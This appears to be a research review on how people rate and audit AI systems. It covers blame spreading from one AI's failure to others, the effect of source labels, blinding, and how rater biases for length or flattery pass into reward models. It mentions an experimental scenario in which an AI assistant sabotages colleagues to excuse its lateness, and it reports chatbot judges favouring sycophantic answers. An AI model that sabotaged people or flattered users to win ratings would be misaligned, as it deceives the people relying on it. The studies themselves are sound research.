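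The "double standard" in the title refers to how much participants' opinions changed. Even after the AI's sabotage, they still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 against 4.15). People have already known many bad humans, so one more gives them no new information. They began with a better opinion of AIs, but had less experience to support it.

The experiments also measured how much the sabotage changed the rating of the assistant itself. The change in the group's rating divided by the change in the assistant's rating is a rough measure of how much participants generalized from the assistant to the group, similar to r in the auditor's calculation.

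| Assistant | Group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Human | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Ezal, an AI | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Ezal, a human | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On this measure, participants in the first experiment carried over about twice as large a share from the chatbot as from the human assistant. That fits Longoni and colleagues' results better than the official finding of no asymmetry does. But the shares are ratios of averages with no margin of error, so they justify little more than repeating the experiment with more people.

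The samples may also be unusual. The researchers recruited 866 people for each experiment, then excluded 139 from the first and 182 from the second for giving incomplete answers or failing checks of attention and understanding. Many of those excluded could not say whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The scenario was strange, with an AI sabotaging its colleagues to excuse its own lateness, so the people who kept track of it may have been more attentive than most.

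### Why a name changes so little

The second experiment gave the assistant a name, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and asked every participant about both groups. It made all three changes at once, so we cannot tell which one stopped the spillover among humans. The wider group seems the most likely cause, because "humans in general" includes the participant and the people she loves.

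People need evidence about a particular AI system to judge it individually, and a name provides none. Participants could not learn from the name "Ezal" who built the assistant, how they trained it, or how it had behaved before. The researchers chose the name after a pilot study with 124 people because it sounded neither very human nor very artificial. It only lets a reader tell one assistant from another, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people go on blaming all AIs even when they judge each one individually.

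The name also identified the wrongdoer, but the question was about the others. An auditor who wants to know whether system B shares system A's fault needs facts about B, or about how B differs from A. When participants in Longoni and colleagues' Study 3 read facts of this kind in a passage on contractors, the gap almost disappeared.

### Alike, or unable to learn?

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings and also found that people generalise more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. They offer another explanation, which is that people believe AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

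This account most directly explains why people would expect the same system to fail again. Longoni and colleagues cite a consistent earlier finding by Berger and colleagues that people lost more confidence in an erring algorithm than in an erring human, unless the algorithm could learn. The account needs a further step to explain why people would also suspect a second system. Perhaps they imagine that a caseworker in Kentucky would hear about the scandal in Arkansas and take more care, whereas Kentucky's algorithm would not change.

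The two explanations overlap, since believing that no AI can learn means believing that AIs are alike in one respect. But they imply different remedies. If perceived similarity is the main cause, an agency should explain that its system comes from another contractor and works differently. If the main cause is the belief that AI can't learn, the agency should explain that engineers studied the other system's failure and corrected their own system. An experiment could give each participant one of these messages, the other, both or neither. Longoni and colleagues tested only a message about differences and did not measure beliefs about learning, so their studies cannot rule out Dai and colleagues' account.

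Either message can mislead. For example, if an agency stresses how different its algorithm is from a neighbouring agency's when both bought the same product, it would be talking people out of a justified worry.

### When the algorithm is the usual choice

People may also judge algorithms harshly because algorithms are new to jobs that people have traditionally done. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,199 participants in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. Participants judged the algorithm or person that had made the error, so the results concern algorithm aversion and don't measure transfer to other systems. They are still relevant to transfer because benefits offices traditionally employ people, so an algorithm was probably the unusual choice in Longoni and colleagues' stories.

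In the first experiment, participants read about a college that reviewed applications using either admissions officers or an algorithm. The text presented one of the two as the convention by stating that the college had used it for ten years, that 85% of comparable institutions did the same, and that the system depended on it. In a test, the officer or the algorithm then missed 16 of 30 past students who had failed to graduate. Participants rated how serious the error was and how concerned they were about it from 1 to 6.

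When using officers was the convention, participants rated the algorithm's error 5.01 on average and the officer's 4.23, with higher ratings meaning harsher judgements. When using the algorithm was the convention, the averages were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mostly because participants judged the officer more harshly. In the second experiment, about inspectors who missed faulty loudspeakers, harsher judgements of the human and milder judgements of the algorithm contributed about equally to the smaller gap.

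The framing had a much larger effect on what participants recommended for the future. When officers were presented as the convention, 55% of participants recommended officers after an officer made errors, but only 11% recommended the algorithm after it made errors. When the algorithm was presented as the convention, the figures were 18% and 19%. In the loudspeaker experiment, presenting the algorithm as the convention changed the figures from 48% and 6% to 7% and 31%, so participants then preferred the algorithm.

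Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that this preference may be reasonable, because a method that most of an industry has used for ten years probably works fairly well, and replacing it costs money. The framing therefore both gave participants information and changed what seemed normal, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also did not register their plans in advance. If the effect is real, people may judge a given AI error less harshly relative to a human one as automation becomes routine, but whether they would also stop holding it against other systems is a separate question.

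### From survey answers to real evaluations

Almost all of this evidence comes from short fictional or adapted stories and ratings on a scale. The ratings are hard to interpret. Participants in Study 2 were told that more than a third of benefit calculations are wrong, and a 7 for "likely to make wrong calculations" could have meant that they expected a few errors from the algorithm or that they expected most of its results to be useless. An auditor needs to know how much someone's expected error rate changed, which can't be calculated from a half-point difference on a seven-point scale.

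Longoni and colleagues paid most participants between 35 and 40 cents, and those in Study 2 a dollar, regardless of their answers. They could not have rewarded accuracy, because the second algorithm was hypothetical and had no known error rate. For the same reason, the studies can't show that participants were wrong. They say in the paper's subtitle that people "overgeneralize", but their results show only that participants generalised more from algorithms' failures than from people's. That may be partly justified, since AI systems can share faults. The researchers argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another because agencies build their own or hire different contractors, but they did not measure how similar the algorithms' errors were.

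A better test would use two real systems with known results. Participants would see the first system's record and forecast how many errors the second made, earning more for a closer forecast. Other participants would do the same for two human workers. The researchers could then compare both sets of forecasts with the actual numbers of errors.

The participants also could not examine the second system, whereas an auditor who runs her own tests should give another system's failure less weight. The people with technical backgrounds in Study 1c were the closest to professional evaluators in these experiments, but they too had only a news story to judge from.

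*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with several unrelated algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others, which suggests that transfer affects behaviour as well as survey answers. The experimenters called this a "one bad apple" effect and linked it to people's confidence in what they and AI could achieve together. That confidence is a third possible explanation for transfer, alongside perceived similarity and the supposed inability to learn.

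People do not always blame the AI system for a failure, however. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) had 219 participants judge a human expert who worked with AI support. Failure lowered all three ratings of trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. The study did not directly test whether the expert lost more trust than the AI, and it did not ask about other AI systems. But if people blame the expert, they may have little distrust to extend to other AI systems.

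Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues tested whether one AI system's good performance improves people's opinion of other systems, as bad performance worsens it. Research on human groups suggests that it can. Manoli and colleagues cite findings that a good experience with one member of an outside group often improves people's opinion of the whole group. If people see all AI systems as alike, they should also treat an excellent one as being as informative about the rest as a terrible one.

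## Do labels such as "AI", a developer's name or a country change the rating?

Participants in the studies on transfer judged a second system without seeing its work. Raters usually see the work, so the system's category should matter less to them. Researchers test whether it still matters with a swapped-label design. They give everyone the same text, but tell a randomly chosen group that it came from one source and the rest that it came from another. Any difference between the groups' average ratings, beyond chance, therefore comes from the label.

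That difference reflects both people's beliefs about the group and how much they like or dislike it. One way to separate the two is to change what people believe about AI and see whether the difference shrinks or grows.

### Exchanging the labels on two texts

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked Mechanical Turk workers in four English-speaking countries to choose between a text by a person and a text by a language model. The texts were Wikipedia introductions and AI rewordings of them, summaries of news articles, and paragraphs arguing for a position. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model produced the AI texts in August 2024, so the quality of the writing is out of date.

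Some workers saw the pair without source labels, some saw it with the correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw it with the labels swapped. Each cell of the table gives the share of 1,800 judgements in which workers chose the text a person had actually written.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
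| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Only the labels are swapped between the last two columns, and the share changes by 33, 37 and 32 percentage points. Roughly this pattern would appear if a third of the choices followed the label whatever the texts said and the rest ignored it, or if all the workers mildly preferred one label. The abstract's figure of "over 30%" is instead the relative rise from the first column to the second, a difference of about 15 or 16 percentage points.

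The set-up probably helped to make these effects so large. Workers had to pick one of two texts that they found about equally good, so even a weak reason could settle the choice. Zhu and colleagues also paid a flat 42 to 60 cents per task, which meant that a worker in a hurry could pick whichever text was marked as human without losing pay.

The two labels always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show whether the human label attracted workers or the AI label put them off. The trust ratings in *Label Over Logic?* suggest that the human label attracted them. That study also tested labels that named both sources. Mean trust for these was between the means for the human and AI labels, at 3.39 when the label named the human first and 3.06 when it named the AI first.

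Zhu and colleagues worry that raters who prefer human work will pass this bias on to AI systems through preference data. This could happen if a developer includes answers written by people and the raters can tell which ones they are. In ordinary preference data, both answers come from AI systems, so the bias gives neither an advantage.

### One article, with or without a line at the end

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ran a gentler test in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. Their sample was much better than most in this field, with 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial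 intelligence".

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six marking it a point lower. Interest in the policy fell by 0.096 on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and concern about online misinformation did not detectably change.

The penalty is far smaller than one might expect from Zhu's figures, though the two scales can't be converted into each other. Wang and colleagues' readers saw only one article, with no text labelled "human" to compare it with, and they saw the label only after reading. Readers who saw no label presumably thought a BBC journalist had written the article, so the 0.163 penalty may include the effect of no longer crediting the article to the BBC.

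Before reading the article, a random half of the sample read a short introduction to generative AI, which mentioned that news media had started using it. Wang and colleagues expected this to increase the penalty, but the penalty shrank by 0.160. Given the overall average, that implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 without the introduction and 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that the introduction made AI-written news seem more normal. It might also have made readers suspicious of the unlabelled article and lowered its ratings, but judging by the averages, most of the change probably came from higher ratings of the labelled one.

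Some penalty for an AI article may have been sensible in 2024, because chatbots do invent facts and the readers could not check what the article said about pilot schemes in Wales or Finland. The researchers did not compare the ratings with a correct answer, so it is unclear how large a reasonable penalty would have been.

### Creative writing, and the remedies that failed

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants typically read and rated one poem or story each. The researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article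 from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

ChatGPT had written the texts in most of the experiments, so readers who believed the AI label may have been noticing real weaknesses. To check, the researchers gave 1,572 people five short stories from 2018 to 2022 that had won prizes from professional judges and were presumably written without AI. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points and the label "a person using an AI model" lowered it by 0.390, so adding a human co-author made almost no difference. In *Label Over Logic?*, by contrast, work labeled as a collaboration scored between work labeled as human and work labeled as AI.

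Much of the project was an attempt to make the penalty go away. The *Online Appendix* describes the attempts one by one:

- The researchers asked some of 3,590 readers to judge a story's objective quality and coherence instead of its artistry. The penalty did not detectably change.
- They had some of 1,526 readers first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, with no detectable effect on the penalty.
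- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a more human description. In one experiment with 864 people this made the penalty larger, but four others found no such change.
- They described the AI as a tool that people use. Readers then marked down the human author who had used the tool about as much as the AI.

Changes to the stories did no better. Alien characters reduced the penalty on two ratings in one experiment but not in the next. I don't think these results prove that nothing works, since some experiments split their participants into eight or more groups and could have missed a modest improvement. But the researchers tried hard, and a remedy with a large and reliable effect would probably have shown up.

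The second attempt, which praised AI's abilities, is the most useful for telling whether readers marked AI stories down because they thought AI incompetent or because they disliked it. If they thought it incompetent, the praise should have raised their ratings, but it didn't. In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, a few neutral sentences removed much of the accuracy penalty. Information may be able to change readers' beliefs about AI's accuracy but not their preference about who writes their poems.

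Raj and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to a perceived lack of authenticity. In every experiment that measured it, readers found the text less authentic under the AI label, and this statistically accounted for the lower ratings. As in other mediation analyses, though, readers may have disliked the text first and judged it less authentic as a result. If the explanation is right, "bias" is a poor description of part of the effect. The label is relevant to a reader who values a poem about grief because somebody grieved, but not to a rater whom a developer has hired to judge the poem's rhythm.

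### Did anyone earn more for being right?

None of these three projects paid for accuracy. Raj and colleagues paid each participant between $1.00 and $1.75 regardless of their answers, and Wang and colleagues' panel gives small rewards for taking part. It would be hard to reward people for rating a poem correctly, because nobody knows the correct rating.

In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, 864 readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The AI label made no detectable difference to how many did. Their choices measured what they wanted to read and involved little money, so they are weak evidence of whether readers judged well. Antoniou paid for correct verdicts and found no effect of the label, but the study had no unpaid group for comparison, so the result can't be attributed to the pay.

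### Does it matter which AI it is?

When an evaluator compares AI products, the label "AI" seldom matters because every product has it. The labels that differ are names and countries, as when she compares "ChatGPT" with a product from a start-up she has never heard of, or a US developer with a Chinese one. Evidence on how these labels affect human raters is limited.

Country is the best studied of these labels. For *The persuasive power of large language models*, 403 American adults debated GPT-4o in April 2026. The researchers introduced it as either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Before the chatbot wrote anything, participants reported less human-like trust in the Chinese-labelled version, meaning trust in its benevolence and integrity. During the debate, they conceded points and argued back about as much with either version, and tests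 designed to support a null result largely supported one.

That careful experiment tested persuasion, which is related to our question but different from it, and participants did not rate the chatbot's answers. Someone can rate an argument poorly and still change their mind because of it a week later.

Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, told 139 people that a fact-checking AI was American or Chinese. The stated country affected how credible participants found the news that the AI flagged, seemingly because it affected how credible they found the AI itself. Knowing more about AI did not change this. The sample was small, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

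A bare label also seems to influence people less than a specific accusation of bias. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports that messages moved support for a policy by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between those labeled as AI-generated, those labeled as written by a human expert and those with no label. But when researchers told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, conversations with it corrected their beliefs 28% less, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). A product's reputation can evidently matter if it includes a claim of political bias.

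There is even less evidence on developers' names. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students chose which pair of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to compare, with the names deliberately visible. This matches how people use such products, but the study can't separate the effect of the brand from the effect of the answers. Raj and colleagues' early experiments named ChatGPT, while later ones said only "an AI model" or "an advanced AI model". The penalty appeared under both descriptions, which suggests that dislike of one company was probably not the cause.

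*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested AI models as raters by swapping the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the texts they judged. Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. It is unknown whether people would respond the same way. I have not come across a convincing version of this test with people, though it would be inexpensive to run. Raters could be shown the same answer under a famous name and an invented one, or as the work of an open-weight model and a closed one.

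### Concerns that have nothing to do with the quality of an answer

Suppose a hospital's evaluator gives a summary of a patient record 3 out of 5 when it is labelled as a Chinese model's and 4 when the same summary is labelled as an American model's. She may think Chinese models summarise badly, or she may think the summary is excellent but object to sending patient records to China. That objection may be legitimate, but it should not affect the summary's score.

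Some users distinguish how well a model writes from how far they trust it. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes a Chinese graduate student who calls ChatGPT powerful but uses DeepSeek because she would rather her information stayed in China. For complaints about her university, she trusts ChatGPT more because she thinks the Chinese government won't know what she said. Another user prefers a domestic product partly because she would know where to seek legal redress if something went wrong.

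An evaluation form should have separate questions for the quality of the output and the risks of dealing with the supplier. The label is weak evidence of quality when raters can read the output itself. It can be strong evidence about the supplier's risks, because the supplier's country affects which government can demand the data and which courts will hear a complaint.

Even then, the evaluator should ask how the hospital would run the system. If the hospital can download the model and run it on its own computers with no outside connection, the records need not leave the building, wherever the developer is based. The supplier's identity may still be relevant to other risks, such as a hidden fault that ordinary testing would miss.

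### Gendered personas

In Han and colleagues' text experiment, an AI manager's described gender made no detectable difference to its ratings, although the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects. Describing the manager as confident and good at solving problems raised its ratings, mainly among participants it had not chosen for the bonus.

The experiment with faces had 1,348 participants and gave a different result, but that result is less certain than it first appears. The researchers made the faces by asking 152 people to choose repeatedly between noisy images, then averaging the choices into, for example, a "high-competence female" face. Participants saw these faces differently, and some found the "male" face rather feminine. Han and colleagues therefore sorted managers by how feminine or masculine each participant had found the face. They asked for these ratings at the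 end, after the manager had awarded the bonus.

Relying on perceived gender gives up the main strength of a swapped-label design, which is random assignment. The study assigned faces at random, but participants who had come to like the manager might have seen its face as more or less feminine. The effects were also small, with perceived gender accounting for less than 1% of the variation in trust and competence ratings, compared with about 6 to 7% for winning or losing.

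These participants favoured feminine faces, contrary to the familiar stereotype that men are more competent. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cui and Yasseri in which participants judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision. Because these results differ, nobody can yet predict which persona will get the kinder rating.

Gender labels may affect behaviour more consistently. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found that participants exploited AI agents labelled female, and distrusted those labelled male, more than they did humans with the same labels. People can exploit a partner without having a low opinion of her competence, so this is compatible with the null result for ratings in the text experiment. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an assistant's advice is sound can avoid these effects by reading the advice as plain text, without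 the assistant's name, voice or face.

### Hiding the name

The general remedy is blinding, which means withholding the source until the rater has given a verdict. On public model-comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the site shows their names only after the visitor has voted. This prevents visitors from using the names to favor a developer they like or a famous laboratory over an unknown one. Blinding also doesn't require changing visitors' opinions, which is an advantage given the poor results of the remedies for the disclosure penalty.

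Blinding hides a name but leaves the style. A regular user may recognise a chatbot by its favourite turns of phrase or the way it lays out a list, and a model may simply mention who made it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their workers could not tell human texts from AI ones, and for two tasks that was so. For summaries, however, workers guessed correctly 57% of the time, which is a good deal better than chance over 1,800 guesses. The AI summaries were longer on average, at 44 words against 36, and that may have given some of them away. (Length and formatting can also sway raters who have no idea of the source.)

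A rater who guesses the source of an answer can let her prejudice about that source affect her rating. To find out how often this happens, an organisation can ask raters which model they think wrote each answer. It should ask after they vote, because asking beforehand, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes raters think about the source.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to 200 medical questions and favoured their own even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this favouritism by about 8%. Perhaps the models recognised their own style, or perhaps a model that writes a certain kind of answer also tends to rate that kind highly. Similarly, a human rater who likes a brisk tone could favour a developer whose models use it, even without caring who wrote each answer.

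Blinding also removes information. A rater loses little by not knowing who wrote an answer she can check, but hiding the source could make her less accurate when she can't check it, as with the contract in German. Blinding hides a system's own record as well as its category. If one of two models has invented legal citations all year, a lawyer should want to know that before relying on either.

So it makes sense to hide the source while raters judge the text, then reveal it before anyone decides what to buy. The hospital's evaluator would score the summaries blind, then learn their sources and consider data protection, past failures and liability. If she keeps both sets of scores, she can see how much knowing the source changed her ratings and whether she'd be willing to justify the change in writing.

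## What do raters and auditors go by when checking an answer is hard?

Hiding a system's name doesn't help a rater tell which of two answers is right. Suppose she has to compare two chatbot answers about whether a tenant may withhold rent. Checking the law would take an hour, and she has three minutes. But she can see at once which answer is longer, which has a tidy list and which is worded more confidently.

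In the evaluator model, errors in raters' impressions are random, so they largely cancel out when a developer collects thousands of ratings. But if raters all favour longer answers, collecting more ratings won't remove that shared bias.

### Features that stand in for quality

Raters have some reason to look at such features. A long answer has room for more facts, a list is easy to scan, and people who use technical terms or speak confidently often know their subject. An answer that agrees with the user is correct whenever the user is correct. But a language model can produce any of these features without the quality that usually comes with them.

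*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several preference datasets in which raters tended to pick the longer answer. It also cites a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. These are correlations, and some of the longer answers were presumably better.

Citations give a cleaner test of what raters go by, because an irrelevant citation adds nothing to an answer. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on AI systems that search the web and estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. Many users apparently noticed that an answer had sources but did not open them.

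Voters don't always behave like this. On a similar site for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found that users clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. Length also mattered less there: its coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. Differences in the voters or the questions could explain this. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people judging comments with academic advice tended to prefer shorter, more informal ones, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones.

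There is less evidence on whether raters go by confident tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines assertiveness bias as a tendency to favour confident answers over hedged ones, but it tests AI judges, not human ones.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features by experiment. They generated answers with GPT-4o and had a language model rewrite each one to exaggerate a single feature:

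- For length, it padded the answer with redundant phrases.
- For structure, it turned prose into a list.
- For jargon, it replaced plain words with technical ones, so that healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis".
- For sycophancy, it praised the user's question and agreed with its framing.
- For vagueness, it replaced a few specific claims with many broad ones.

The model then rewrote the answer again without the exaggeration. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewritten versions, so that neither could win just because a model had polished it. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and used the majority choice. For every feature except vagueness, they describe the voters as Prolific workers in the US and UK who had passed a test for AI tasks. These workers had to justify each choice in writing.

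The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. A reward model learns from preference data to predict which answer people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The chatbot judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

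Human voters slightly disliked these features, while a reward model favored them. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning averaged −0.12 for the voters and was +0.36 for the model. Lists were an exception, since people chose them about as often as the reward models did. The human majority came from only three crowd workers, so 39.4% is a rate of disagreement, not an error rate.

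Raters may be easier to sway in ordinary work. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list, raters had picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had picked it 54.4% of the time. Workers in the experiment chose jargon less often than the raters in this data did. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable. In ordinary pairs, jargon may also accompany real expertise, and a subtle compliment is harder to spot than gushing praise for a question about exercise. Having to write a justification probably also made the workers more careful.

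Public voting sites lack most of these safeguards. One of them, the French government's compar:IA, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that visitors may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that use more emojis. Visitors may also give too much weight to an answer's opening, reward agreement and neat formatting, or mark down models that respond slowly. Some may vote without reading both answers.

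Termignon and colleagues take these warnings from other research and general considerations, and did not measure the biases on their own site. Visitors are not paid to vote, so they have no financial reason to rush, but they vote without an account, so the site has no information about their age, education or politics.

### How a shortcut becomes part of a chatbot

Developers often use the Bradley-Terry model to turn raters' choices into scores. It assigns each answer a reward r, which should represent quality, and assumes that a larger difference in reward makes the better answer more likely to win. With a term for bias, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

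P(A preferred) = σ(rA − rB + b(xA − xB)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Here x is the amount of a feature such as length, and b is how strongly raters favour that feature for its own sake.

Suppose that A is worse than B by 0.3 but one unit longer, and that b is 0.4. Raters with no bias would choose A in σ(−0.3), or 42.6%, of comparisons. Raters with this bias would choose A, the worse answer, in σ(0.1), or 52.5%.

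A standard reward model has no b term, so it can fit a 52.5% win rate only by giving A a reward 0.1 higher than B's, when A's should be 0.3 lower. If this happens across many pairs, the model learns r + 0.4x, which treats each extra unit of length as 0.4 units of quality. More votes from the same raters would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The developer then trains the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. If training works perfectly, a reward difference of d between two answers multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, accurate rewards would cut the odds of A against B to a twentieth of what they were, while the biased rewards raise them 2.7 times. The raters' bias moved their votes by only ten percentage points, but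 it makes the odds of A, the worse answer, about 55 times what they should be. Real training isn't perfect, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chatbots that endorse a user's false belief.

### Taking the bias out again

The obvious correction is to put b back into the model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The developer names a feature, and the method estimates how far raters lean towards it. If raters favour long answers, for example, the chatbot learns less when the longer answer wins, because the bias explains part of the win, and more when the shorter one wins. Choices between answers of equal length count as usual.

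Ferrara and colleagues first tested the correction on biases they had planted. They signed answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 raters who on average favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. Before DPO, the smaller of their two main models signed with a woman's name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, and the corrected version raised it to about 55%. Across both models and both kinds of name, the correction removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused.

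They also used real choices by 227 raters. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correction reduced this to between 335 and 341. It removed about half of the added length in the larger model too. Removing half may be the right amount or too little, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

The researchers therefore also checked whether the trained model still predicted raters' choices better when the answers differed in length than when they didn't, which would suggest that it had learned the bias. This gap fell from 0.13 to between 0 and 0.02 in the smaller model, and from about 0.09 to between 0.03 and 0.05 in the larger one.

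No amount of voting can show how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose length has no value and raters overrate it by 0.4 per unit. They will vote as they would if each unit were worth 0.4 and they had no bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes reveal only how raters' biases differ. By default, their method keeps a feature such as length as common as it was in the starting model, which preserves any bias that model already had. A developer can set another target, but has to justify it on grounds other than the votes.

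The correction also covers only the features that the developer names. At its published strength, R-DPO, an earlier correction for length, shortened the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats this shift from one bias to another as a general danger of correcting one bias at a time. It also cites work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters favoured the longer answer.

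Bharadwaj and colleagues tried another remedy, adding training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Their reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not overrated compared with people, so correcting an assumed bias without measuring it can do harm.

The evidence for BA-DPO comes from fairly small models (at most 8 billion parameters), one set of real raters and two surface features. Nobody has yet shown that it removes a real social prejudice from real preference data. It may still help developers to manage raters, because in the simulation its estimates of individual raters' biases correlated at 0.95 or more with the planted ones. A developer could use such estimates to look for raters who lean unusually far towards some feature, but this would miss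 a bias that all the raters shared equally.

### A proposal about raters under strain

A rater's working conditions could also change her judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort, in which case their votes would partly reflect their own state.

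In their example, strain affects 20% of votes, and in those votes a comforting answer is 15 percentage points more likely to win. Its overall win rate therefore rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. If the two answers are equally good, the comforting one wins 53% of the time instead of 50%, and a reward model would give it a reward about 0.12 higher.

Adding more raters would not remove this shift. If the raters share an employer and a workload, they would also add less information than their number suggests. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent raters.

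These figures are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that preference raters' choices shift in this way, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They propose an audit and make five predictions, one of which is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows as she sees more distressing material. Testing this prediction requires individual raters' records, which developers hold. The hypothesis loses support if choices stay stable over time after researchers account for changes in topic, model and instructions.

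### Auditors who ask whether a difference seems plausible

When an auditor finds that a system treats two groups of people differently, she has to decide whether the difference is a fault. If she has no standard to apply, she may go by whether the difference seems plausible. That depends on what she already believes about the two groups, so stereotypes about people, rather than about AI systems, can mislead her.

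Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a glimpse of this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 write everyday scenarios with two reasonable actions, then play 20 characters from each of several groups that differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. In one scenario, characters could take a printed name tag or make their own. The researchers searched for cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly, rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, and kept 506 cases that did. Because they selected cases this way, the number doesn't measure how common bias is.

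They then showed 500 US adults from Prolific pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and asked which of the two deserved priority for an AI-bias review. They paid each participant a flat $3 and collected 8,010 choices in total. They also analysed 451 explanations that 88 of the participants gave for their choices.

In nine explanations, seven participants rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. In one case, male characters had called caregivers more often than female characters had, and a participant objected that women are surely more attentive to children. In another 13 explanations, eight participants endorsed a difference because it matched a stereotype, such as men being less involved with children.

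That is 2% and 3% of the explanations, enough to show that auditors sometimes reason this way but not how often. In the researchers' broader classification, auditors more often flagged a difference as stereotyping (40 explanations) than set one aside as realistic (28).

Plausibility would be a poor test even if everyone's beliefs were accurate. Suppose mothers do answer more school calls than fathers. An AI assistant that forwards every school message to the mother would match the average and still be wrong for many families. An auditor who asks only whether the pattern is realistic would approve the assistant.

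Participants who judged the same pair chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But by combining the choices, Alexander and colleagues could place 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices at random. A large crowd may therefore help to rank cases even though one member's opinion is of very little use on its own.

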